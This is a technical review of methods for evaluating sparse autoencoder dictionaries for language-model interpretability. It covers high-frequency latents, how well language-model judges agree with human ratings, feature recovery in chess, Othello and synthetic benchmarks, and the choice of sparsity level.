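The number of high-frequency latents differs between designs much more clearly than the human ratings do. Anthropic's June comparison includes these counts:

| Dictionary | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
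| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic's team writes that both newer designs had more dense latents than the standard one. For the gated dictionary, this is true only at the lower threshold. The TopK dictionary with k = 20 had about four times as many latents above 1% as the standard dictionary, even though its code was sparser.

The comparison in the JumpReLU study also depends on the threshold for calling a latent frequent. Gated dictionaries had the fewest latents active on over 10% of tokens, but they had about as many active on over 1% as JumpReLU dictionaries, and sometimes considerably more. At an L0 of about 70, they had an extra group of latents active on 1% to 10% of tokens. Gated training may therefore split what one very frequent latent would represent among several moderately frequent ones.

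High-frequency latents seem easier to interpret when the code is sparser. In a TopK dictionary with k = 100, Anthropic's team found dozens of latents that were active on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. Some dictionaries with high k also had several latents that were active on 20% to 50% of tokens and had no clear explanation. The team was more satisfied with the most frequent latents in a dictionary with k = 20 and 256,000 latents, and recommended aiming for sparser codes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that high-frequency JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable, but that their interpretability improved as the code became sparser.

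Human ratings of randomly chosen latents provide almost no information about this problem. In the JumpReLU study, latents active on over 10% of tokens made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary, so a random sample of 135 latents would have less than an 8% chance of including one. But if a dictionary had 80 such latents, at least 8 would be active on an average token, so someone inspecting the latents active on a particular sentence would see them constantly.

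In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, a dictionary in which most latents each detect one specific pair of tokens while a small group of unreadable latents does all the reconstruction. A random sample of latents would make this dictionary look highly interpretable. They recommend weighting each latent in proportion to how often it is active.

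### Can training remove them?

JumpReLU's L0 penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, as Smith and colleagues explain, so it does not discourage high-frequency latents in particular. One latent that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 50 latents that are each active on 1%.

They therefore added a term that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. If p is the share of tokens on which a latent is active, its cost is proportional to

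p + p²/s

where s sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With s = 0.1, a latent active on half of all tokens costs 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. The 50 rarer latents together cost 50 × (0.01 + 0.001) = 0.55. The dictionary can still have a very frequent latent, but only if that latent greatly improves the reconstruction.

The researchers tested the new penalty on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of 131,000 latents. It removed most of the high-frequency latents and left the frequencies of the others largely unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary L0 penalty but still compared favourably with that of TopK and gated dictionaries.

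This result counts against the earlier suggestion that gated dictionaries may reconstruct activations almost as well as is possible without high-frequency latents, though the evidence comes from only one layer.

However, in the online discussion *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a commenter who had trained such dictionaries wrote that replacing JumpReLU's L0 penalty with an L1 penalty worsened its frontier, leaving it not significantly better than the gated design's. The commenter guessed that this change would also remove the high-frequency latents but had not checked. If the guess is right, the L0 penalty produces both JumpReLU's lead and its high-frequency latents, though the squared term suggests that the two can be separated.

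Removing high-frequency latents may not make a dictionary easier to understand. Smith and colleagues warn that their penalty could split each one into several less frequent latents that are just as hard to understand, and that gated training might do the same. They are also unsure whether high-frequency latents should be removed at all, since some may represent something real.

### Are high-frequency latents a fault?

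Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether high-frequency latents come from the training method or from the language model. They worked with layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B:

1. They trained a dictionary and found the directions of its latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens.
2. They removed from every activation the part that lies in the space spanned by those directions.
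3. They trained a new dictionary on what remained.

The new dictionary had almost no high-frequency latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, and training for longer did not reduce their number. The high-frequency latents therefore seem to reflect something in the activations, though this alone does not show that the model uses it.

Many high-frequency latents came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Such a pair can represent a single quantity that takes both positive and negative values. AbsTopK would need only one signed latent to represent it. If the quantity is rarely zero, one latent of the pair will be active on most tokens.

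Sun and colleagues identified what some of these latents do. Several track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, mostly in the last layer, raise or lower the probability that the next token begins with a particular letter. One pair closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing one of the pair's directions changed that uncertainty far more than removing the directions of random latents.

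A rater who looks for a shared topic in a latent's strongest examples could easily mark such latents as uninterpretable. For example, the passages that most strongly activate a position latent may share only the token's position.

Other latents appear to change their meaning from text to text. One pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model towards each latent in turn and used a language model to judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. Raters normally see examples from many texts, so they would probably find no pattern in a latent like this.

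These explanations cover fewer than half of the high-frequency latents, and most of the analysis is of JumpReLU dictionaries for a single model. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining latents are noisy mixtures of several sparse features. Others may span the right space without matching any of the model's own directions, because latents that are nearly always active together can reconstruct the same activations in many different combinations.

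## Do language-model judges rank the designs as people do?

The blinded studies had too few ratings to detect a modest difference between designs. Researchers often use language models as judges instead, because they can score thousands of latents cheaply. But the larger sample helps only if the models' scores agree with people's judgments.

### Scoring a latent from a description

In automated interpretability, one language model, the explainer, describes a latent, and another, the judge, uses the description to predict where the latent activates.

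Suppose a latent activates on the names of string instruments. Its strongest examples mention cellos, violins and guitars, so the explainer describes it as "names of musical instruments", which is slightly too broad.

Simulation tests this description word by word:

1. The judge reads "The cello and the drum stopped" and predicts an activation for each word: 0, 9, 0, 0, 9, 0.
2. The researcher runs the autoencoder on the same text and records the real activations: 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0.
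3. The score is the correlation between the two lists, here 0.63.

If the text had mentioned the cello but not the drum, the correlation would have been 1. In practice, researchers use many texts and make a prediction for every token.

Detection asks only whether the latent activates anywhere in a text:

1. The researcher mixes, say, four texts that activate the latent with six random texts that do not.
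2. The judge picks the texts that fit the description.
3. The score is the share of texts that the judge classifies correctly.

If none of the random texts mentions an instrument, the judge gets all ten right. A random text about drums would lower the score to nine out of ten, but few random texts mention drums, so detection will usually miss the fault in the description.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that scoring 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation. Fuzzing, the test used in the transcoder comparison, checks individual tokens, so a description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

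### Intruder tests

A low score may mean that a latent is hard to understand, or only that the explainer described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this ambiguity with a test that needs no description of the latent.

A person or a language model sees five short texts and has to find the intruder, the only one that does not activate the latent. The other four activate it about equally strongly. The tokens that activate the latent are highlighted in those four, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. For the string-instrument latent, the highlighted words might be "violin", "cello", "harp", "guitar" and "Tuesday". Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

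Paulo and Belrose took the intruder test themselves on 56 latents from TopK dictionaries for the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder in 65% of trials, and in 78% when the other texts came from the top tenth of the latent's activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on one in seven.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in a similar order to people, with a rank correlation of 0.85. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two people agreed with each other about as closely (0.87), though they saw only three to five trials per latent. People usually found more intruders than Claude did, which suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns that people would miss. The choice of judge matters, since a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right in only 27% of trials.

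The test shows that the activating texts have something recognisable in common, but it doesn't show that the person knows exactly what it is. For example, someone who thought the latent responded to every musical instrument would still pick "Tuesday".

### How closely do the scores agree?

Three studies compared judges with people on the same latents. In Paulo and colleagues' 2024 study, people rated on a four-point scale how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts. Paulo and Belrose compared their own intruder results with several automated scores. Jin and colleagues, who proposed the C2R penalty against absorption, had three annotators serve as both explainer and judge for 30 latents, describing each one and then predicting which of 15 new texts would activate it.

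| Study | Human task | Automated method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Rating descriptions | Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Rating descriptions | Simulation | 0.60 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Rating descriptions | Detection | 0.59 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Intruder test | Intruder test | 0.84 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Intruder test | Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Intruder test | Detection | 0.50 |
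| Jin and colleagues | Describing and predicting | Detection | 0.74 |

The figures from the 2024 study are rank correlations, and the others are ordinary correlations. Agreement was closest when the model and the people both did the intruder test. Detection, the kind of test behind SAEBench's automated scores, correlated at only 0.50 with people's intruder results, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those results between latents.

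Jin and colleagues also report that the judge, GPT-5-mini, made the same prediction as the annotators for 97.3% of texts. That percentage measures agreement on individual texts, while the correlation of 0.74 compares the scores of whole latents, so the two figures are compatible.

Each annotator made 450 predictions, so a match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements. In each of them, either the judge or the annotator was right, so their scores for that latent move apart by one text out of 15. Suppose the 12 disagreements affect 12 different latents, with the judge right in half of them. The average squared difference between the two scores is then 12/30. If the latents' scores had a standard deviation of 3 texts, the correlation would be

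1 − (12/30) / (2 × 3²) ≈ 0.98

But most latents in this study probably scored close to the maximum, since the averages for these designs were about 92%. With a standard deviation of 0.88 texts, the same 12 disagreements give

1 − (12/30) / (2 × 0.88²) ≈ 0.74

GPT-5-mini can therefore predict individual texts much as a person would but still be unreliable at ranking latents when nearly all of them score well. The correlation of 0.74 is also uncertain, since it ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 between annotators and, with 30 latents, its 95% interval is about 0.52 to 0.87.

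A judge whose scores for individual latents correlate highly with people's scores could still rank the designs differently. It could order the latents within every dictionary as people do but score all of one design's latents slightly too high.

### Weak activations and broad descriptions

Such a bias could come from the treatment of weak activations. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy on the intruder test was up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest, but was clearly above chance even for the weakest.

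They also tried a version in which all five texts activated the latent, but one, the intruder, did so at a different strength. When four texts came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. If most latents stood for a single property that is either present or absent, strong and weak examples would look alike and the model would do no better than chance.

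An explainer given only the strongest examples tends to write a precise description that fails on weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling from the whole range made some descriptions too broad to be informative. Scoring descriptions only on strong examples would hide their failures on weaker ones. This could distort comparisons between designs that differ in how many weak activations they have, such as TopK and standard dictionaries.

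Broad descriptions can also get high scores. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured purity, which is high when only texts containing the described concept activate a unit strongly. It tested neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using descriptions from an explainer trained to do well on simulation. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the sample as a whole. *FADE* did not repeat this comparison on autoencoder latents, but latents with high simulation scores could also have low purity.

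In another example, a unit responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Texts written to fit this description did not activate the unit strongly, because the description left out the rest of the expression.

Judges are least reliable in borderline cases. Puri and colleagues had several models rate how clearly texts expressed the concepts described for Gemma Scope latents. GPT-4o mini, the judge in SAEBench, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, and only 45% of those it rated as partly expressing it. A test that compares clear examples with random texts mostly avoids borderline cases, so it may miss differences between designs that appear only in them.

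### Latents that stay silent

A description can fit every text that activates a latent and still fit many others that do not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. Sensitivity is the probability that a latent activates on texts similar to its known examples. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, but their method can detect the problem whatever its cause and for any concept:

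1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent.
2. Give them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, without a description, and ask for ten similar texts.
3. Run the autoencoder on the new texts and record the share that activate the latent.

If the string-instrument latent activated on seven of ten new texts about violins and cellos, its sensitivity would be 0.7.

Some latents with good automated scores had low sensitivity. Of 2,061 latents tested in a million-latent Gemma Scope dictionary, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between automated score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

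A low result could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. To check this, people compared texts with a latent's known examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated, but rated all 16 texts written for other latents as unrelated or only weakly related. The sample was small, but the ratings suggest that most of the failures came from the latents rather than the texts.

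Sensitivity fell as dictionaries became wider. In Gemma Scope, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. SAEBench's automated interpretability scores improved with width, so a researcher would choose a wide dictionary by that measure and a narrow one by sensitivity. At a fixed width, sensitivity was higher when more latents were active on each token.

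Tian and colleagues also tested the seven SAEBench designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The standard ReLU design had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma-2-2B and was among the lowest on Pythia-160M. The results were too noisy to rank the other designs. Sensitivity declined with width in all seven, including Matryoshka, so reducing absorption does not fully prevent the decline.

These results describe only part of each dictionary. The researchers excluded rare latents and those that often stopped activating when the text was shortened. This removed 35% of latents from the SAEBench dictionaries on average, and 79% from Gemma Scope's million-latent dictionaries.

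### What judges find when they compare designs

In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used simulation with Gemini Flash to score 1,000 latents from each of 154 gated, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries, far more than their human raters could. The average score rose slightly from gated to JumpReLU, and apparently again from JumpReLU to TopK. These differences were small compared with the variation within each design.

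With about 51,000 latents per design, sampling error is tiny. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 and were independent, the 95% margin on a difference between two designs would be about 0.004. But a larger sample would not reduce the bias that arises if Gemini Flash can predict one design's activations more easily for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

The small differences are harder to interpret for two reasons. The researchers pooled dictionaries with very different sparsity levels, which can affect the scores. They also tested each description on the same texts that Gemini Flash had used to write it, although the model did not see the true activations when it predicted them. The test therefore could not show whether a description worked on new texts or whether the latent was silent on similar texts.

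*CE-Bench*, which scored TopK and p-annealing highest, does not use a language-model judge. Its data are 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, and its score combines three parts:

- **Contrast** is high if some latent's average activation differs greatly between the two stories in a pair.
- **Independence** is high if some latent responds to a pair very differently from how it responds to the stories on average.
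- **A sparsity term**, multiplied by 0.25, is subtracted from the sum of the other two.

*CE-Bench* uses a weight of 0.25 because it gave the closest overall match to SAEBench's judge scores, raising the rank correlation with them from 0.55 to 0.71. The benchmark's score is therefore partly a prediction of what a judge would say. Contrast and independence also depend only on the most responsive latent for each pair of stories, so they provide little information about a typical latent.

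Jin and colleagues got a different result for TopK on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, also with about 65,000 latents per dictionary. GPT-5-mini gave TopK the lowest average score of five designs:

| Design | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Repeated training runs (GPT-5-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2R with BatchTopK | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.931 |
| BatchTopK | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.930 |
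| Matryoshka | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.931 |
| TopK | 0.876 | 0.874 | – |

The larger GPT-5 ranked the designs in the same order, so the two judges scored the same dictionaries similarly. But the small differences between designs might not survive retraining. When the researchers trained four of the designs five times each, at an L0 of 100, the average scores were almost identical and varied by about 0.01 between runs. TopK's larger deficit might survive, but the repeated runs did not include TopK.

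Language-model judges can distinguish between designs when the difference is large enough. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tested dictionaries whose directions each have only a few non-zero entries. Two language models rated 25 latents per design for coherence on a five-point scale, with the design hidden. A version with 200 non-zero entries per direction averaged 3.72 and an ordinary dictionary averaged 3.59, a difference well within the margin of error. A version with only seven non-zero entries was clearly worse, averaging 2.83.

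When designs differ only slightly, which one scores higher can depend on the scoring method. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard dictionaries using the same texts, models and prompts in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. On Pythia-160M, the largest difference was 0.44 standard deviations, between Matryoshka and standard dictionaries on simulation. The same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing and 0.10 on purity. On Apertus-8B, a larger model, all differences were small. A design that scored higher by one method did not consistently do so by the others.

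With about 250 latents per design, chance would produce differences of up to roughly 0.18 standard deviations, so the simulation result is probably not due to chance. But without human ratings, we can't tell whether simulation detected a real difference that fuzzing missed or was merely biased toward one design.

Comparing scores from different papers is even riskier. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the source of the texts, the random choice of examples, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices caused more variation in the scores than the choice of dictionary did, for every method and both models. When only the source of the texts changed, the average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, while the detection score ranged only from 0.66 to 0.69.

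Automated scores have the statistical power that the human studies lacked, but so far they have not produced a consistent ranking of TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, gated and Matryoshka dictionaries. To test whether small differences between the designs' automated scores reflect what people can understand, researchers would need a much larger blinded study in which people and language-model judges score the same latents.

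## Which designs recover the right features when these are known?

A latent can score well with a language-model judge without matching a feature of the model. As Shi and colleagues point out, the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers normally judge a dictionary indirectly. In a few settings, however, they know at least some of the features and can compare the latents with them directly.

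Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders on models that play board games, on a sentence pattern that GPT-2 small completes by a well-understood mechanism, and on artificial activations built from directions the researchers chose. The full set of correct features is known only for the artificial activations, which are also the least like a language model's. For a trained model, researchers can list properties that it must represent, but the model may divide them into features differently.

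### Board games

In the study that introduced p-annealing, Karvonen and colleagues used two small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts list only the moves, yet linear probes can recover almost the whole board from the models' activations. A dictionary that captures what these models represent should therefore include features for the state of the board.

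The researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries on each model and compared the latents with a list of properties. For chess, each property is a type of piece on a particular square, which gives 12 × 64 = 768 properties. They left out pieces on their starting squares, because those could be predicted from how far the game had gone. In the chess model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, a dictionary scored 0.52 when those pieces were counted and 0.01 when they were left out.

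The study has two main scores, both based on F1:

- **Coverage** finds the single latent that best predicts each property and averages the F1 scores of these latents.
- **Board reconstruction** uses the latents together. It first finds every latent that is at least 95% precise for some property in 1,000 games. In 1,000 other games, it predicts a property whenever one of its latents is active, then compares the predicted board with the real one.

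Suppose a knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and each of five latents detects it with a different arrangement of pawns, covering 20 positions. Every latent has perfect precision but finds only a fifth of the cases, so the best F1 score is 0.33. Together the five latents find all 100 cases, and the reconstruction is perfect.

The table gives the best scores. The random model has the same architecture as the trained one, but its weights are random.

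| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Dictionary, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries represented most of the board state, but seldom with one latent for each piece and square. Many latents detected combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. An appendix gives lower best scores for chess, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, so the exact figures are uncertain. The gap between dictionaries and probes is large with either set of scores.

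Gated and p-annealed dictionaries both had better coverage than standard ones. The two had about equal coverage, even where the gated ones recovered more of the chess model's loss. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better on both board scores than those with 4,096, although the two widths looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered. The frontier between L0 and loss recovered was still a rough guide, because the best board scores came from dictionaries near its bend, where allowing more active latents starts to add little fidelity.

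Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries, which did so well on SAEBench, scored much like ReLU, p-annealed, gated and TopK dictionaries here up to an L0 of about 150, and somewhat worse above it. They point out that the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is already a lot. Matryoshka training may also have helped little because it protects general latents from specific ones, and the listed properties of pieces and squares are all about equally specific.

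*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a later Othello study, tested a different question, whether illegal moves can be detected from how far the model's activations shift between consecutive moves. Its detector flags a move if these shifts become unusually small from that move onwards. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time with the raw activations and about 75% of the time with a gated dictionary's latents, the best result among eight designs. The detector measures distances across all the latents at once, so the result doesn't show that any single gated latent matches a rule of the game.

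*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the chess and Othello study, reports that the Othello model's raw MLP activations also did quite well on coverage, so some features of the board may be found without a dictionary.

### A sentence with a known circuit

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested dictionaries on ordinary words. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because the model has to name the person who receives the book, not the subject, who gives it.

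Earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible. Some detect which name occurs twice and where, others use this information to steer attention away from that name, and a final group copies the remaining name. Three facts about each sentence therefore matter: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which comes first.

Makelov and colleagues used these facts to build a supervised dictionary as a standard of comparison. Its direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. The overall average plus three such directions, one for each fact, closely approximates the real activation. To change Mary to Alice, one subtracts the direction for Mary and adds the direction for Alice.

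They then put the learned dictionaries through three tests:

- **Sufficiency** replaces the activations of a group of heads with their reconstructions. The untouched model favours the right name over the wrong one by about 3.3 on a logarithmic scale. If it still favours the right name by 3.0, the score is 3.0/3.3, or 0.91.
- **Necessity** does the reverse. It keeps only what the dictionary failed to reconstruct and adds the average activation. If the dictionary had captured everything relevant, the model should now do as badly as it does on the average activation alone.
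- **Sparse control** tries to change one fact by exchanging very few latents, two in the main results. An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it would with the activation from a sentence in which that fact really is different.

A dictionary could do well on control by having one latent for every combination of the three facts, because swapping that latent would change any fact by overwriting all of them. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

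Standard dictionaries trained on sentences of this one pattern did well on sufficiency and necessity, but those trained on general web text did not. On control, standard dictionaries were markedly worse than the supervised one, even when trained on the pattern. Gated dictionaries came close to the supervised one and TopK dictionaries came closer, especially when a search could pick whichever latents worked best for each edit. The gap was wider when the researchers picked latents by how well they matched a name or position, which is closer to what a person reading the latents would do.

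This changed the paper's conclusion. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had reported in the first version that sparse autoencoders were less successful than supervised features at controlling the model.

However, the researchers gave TopK an advantage by setting k to 3, the number of facts that matter, which they could do only because they knew that number in advance. They also improved how they selected dictionaries for control when they tried the newer designs. The gated and TopK results come from dictionaries trained only on this sentence pattern, so they show what these designs can do in a narrow domain with a well-chosen L0, and dictionaries for general use have neither advantage.

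### Artificial activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, did without a language model altogether. They generated activations with 768 dimensions from 16,384 known feature directions. Each activation takes three steps:

1. Choose which features are active. The most common feature has a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. Weak random correlations link the features further.
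2. Give each active feature a strength, usually around 4 to 5. A child is stronger when its parent is.
3. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, and add the results to a fixed offset.

Each activation contains 34 active features on average. Because there are many more features than dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The researchers estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2b would have similar overlap if it represented a billion features.

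They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because the same is probably true of dictionaries for real models. One score pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity between their directions. The other is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature.

Matryoshka dictionaries did best on both scores, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK came in between, with nearly equal results. The Matryoshka result agrees with SAEBench's finding that nested training reduces fidelity somewhat but improves other measures, and here the difference could not have come from a label, judge or classifier.

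The data may have favoured Matryoshka, though, because two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, the structure its training assumes. The ranking held when the researchers varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchies, but all of these variants kept a hierarchy. On the board games, where the listed properties have little hierarchy, Matryoshka had no advantage. When the researchers made features vary greatly in strength, the standard design's directions matched the true ones better than any other design's.

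Even the best Matryoshka dictionaries reached an F1 score of only about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to identify those features more accurately. Some gap is unsurprising because the probes were trained with labels and the dictionaries were not. Nonlinear features can't explain the gap, since every feature in this data is a linear direction, as sparse autoencoders assume.

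Chanin later used the same generator to check some of SAEBench's tests on 35 trained dictionaries of five designs. Sparse probing scores agreed fairly well with how closely the latents matched the true directions. Scores on targeted probe perturbation with ten latents removed had almost no correlation with that match. On spurious correlation removal, a dictionary made of exactly the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Partly because of these failures, Chanin advises against using the last two tests.

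### Why matching pursuit reconstructs well and recovers poorly

A matching-pursuit autoencoder has no separate encoder. It selects its k latents one at a time, each to fit the part of the activation that the earlier ones haven't reconstructed, so it can fit the activation more closely than a single linear step can.

The trouble comes from features that the dictionary lacks. Suppose an activation contains two orthogonal features, a and b, each with strength 1, and the dictionary has a latent for a but none for b. The first step removes a and leaves b. If the dictionary also contains an unrelated direction c that has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with b, the next step may choose c with an activation of 0.3. This reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.91, but the code now includes a feature that isn't in the activation.

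Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by putting the same features into fewer dimensions, which makes them overlap more. The other designs then explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its latents matched the true features less well because it used accidental overlaps to improve the fit. This may be one reason the simple linear encoder has been so hard to beat, despite its known theoretical limits.

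An earlier test, reported in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), had suggested the opposite. On small hierarchical data, a matching-pursuit autoencoder recovered exactly which features were active and how strongly. Success on a small problem with few competing directions evidently does not guarantee success on one with many, so the size of a synthetic test matters as much as its realism.

### When L0 is wrong

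*Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 has a correct value, and that latents mix correlated features when L0 is below it. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice when they compare designs.

Allowing too few latents per token can make a wrong direction reconstruct the data better than the right one. Suppose two features are at right angles, each with strength 1, and a dictionary has a latent for each but may use only one per token. The first latent handles two equally common kinds of token, those with the first feature alone and those with both. If its direction is exactly right, at (1, 0), the squared error is 0 on the first kind and 1 on the second, an average of 0.5. If its direction tilts to (0.8, 0.6), the errors are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.2. With two latents allowed per token, the right directions would give no error.

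This resembles hedging, but hedging happens because the dictionary has too few latents, and here it has enough. The two problems can need opposite remedies. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues found that a strong L1 penalty could prevent the mixing when two features were only loosely correlated, because a tilted latent would also activate on tokens that have only the second feature.

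The experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* confirm the calculation. In a model with five features, of which two were active on average, a dictionary that started with the correct directions drifted away from them when its L0 was 1.8 instead of 2. When two features tended to occur together, each one's latent gained some of the other feature. When they tended to exclude each other, the amount gained was negative, so a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

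A larger model had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, which is too low, the trained dictionary had a lower squared error than the correct one (2.73 versus 4.88), even though every latent mixed features. At an L0 of 18, which is too high, some latents mixed features but many were still right. Correcting L0 partway through training worked when it started too high but failed when it started too low, so it is safer to guess too high.

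Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests measuring how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another, since latents that mix features share components. In the toy model, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same point. Similarity was nearly flat above that point for Gemma, so the method is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one.

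If the right L0 is roughly 200, many comparisons between designs used the wrong L0. SAEBench's clearest differences appeared below that value. In that range, a design may score higher on loss recovered because it mixes features more effectively, and Matryoshka may lead on other tests partly because it is less harmed by an L0 that is too low for every design.

The best L0 may also differ between designs. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, BatchTopK's directions were least similar at an L0 of about 200 and JumpReLU's at 250 to 300. JumpReLU was also much better at sparse probing when L0 was high, perhaps because each of its latents has its own threshold. A comparison at an L0 of 50 would not show this difference. The best L0 probably depends on width too. In *SynthSAEBench*, an L0 of about 25 suited most designs although 34 features were active on average, which makes sense if the dictionary has room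 for only a quarter of all the features.

### Are these the features people look for?

The model may not use the features that these tests treat as known. The chess researchers also tested strategic properties such as forks and pins. Their best dictionaries detected forks with a coverage of only 0.38, but a linear probe reached only 0.68, so the model may not represent forks as a direction. Missing a feature that the model lacks should not lower a dictionary's score. Similarly, latents for a pawn and a knight together count against coverage even if the model uses that combination.

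The three facts used for indirect object identification are better supported, because they came from research into how the model does the task. But they are names and positions in a fixed template, whereas people hope to find themes and topics in a large dictionary. The artificial features have no meaning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that a design that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to succeed on a real model. They had to guess how many features a language model has, how those features correlate and how deep their hierarchies go.

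The SAEs that best recover the right features may also not be the ones with the easiest latents to interpret. In SAEBench, latents tended to get better automated interpretability scores at low L0, where *Sparse but Wrong* finds the most mixing of features. A latent that mixes in a little of several other features can still score well if the examples that activate it most strongly all fit one description.

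A human concept may not correspond to a single feature either. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. A dictionary that recovered both exactly would have no single latent for the concept, so someone looking for one could conclude that the dictionary had failed.

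## How much do the scores owe to what the dictionary learned?

Even when nobody knows the right features, researchers can check how much a score depends on learning by testing a dictionary that had little chance to learn them. If that dictionary scores nearly as well as a fully trained one, small gaps between designs mean little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built such controls by fixing parts of a dictionary at random values. On several tests, the controls scored close to trained dictionaries, although they could still learn through the parts that weren't fixed.

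### Good reconstructions from wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues first used artificial activations with known directions. Each activation had 100 dimensions and contained about 20 active features out of 3,200. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so their width and sparsity matched the data.

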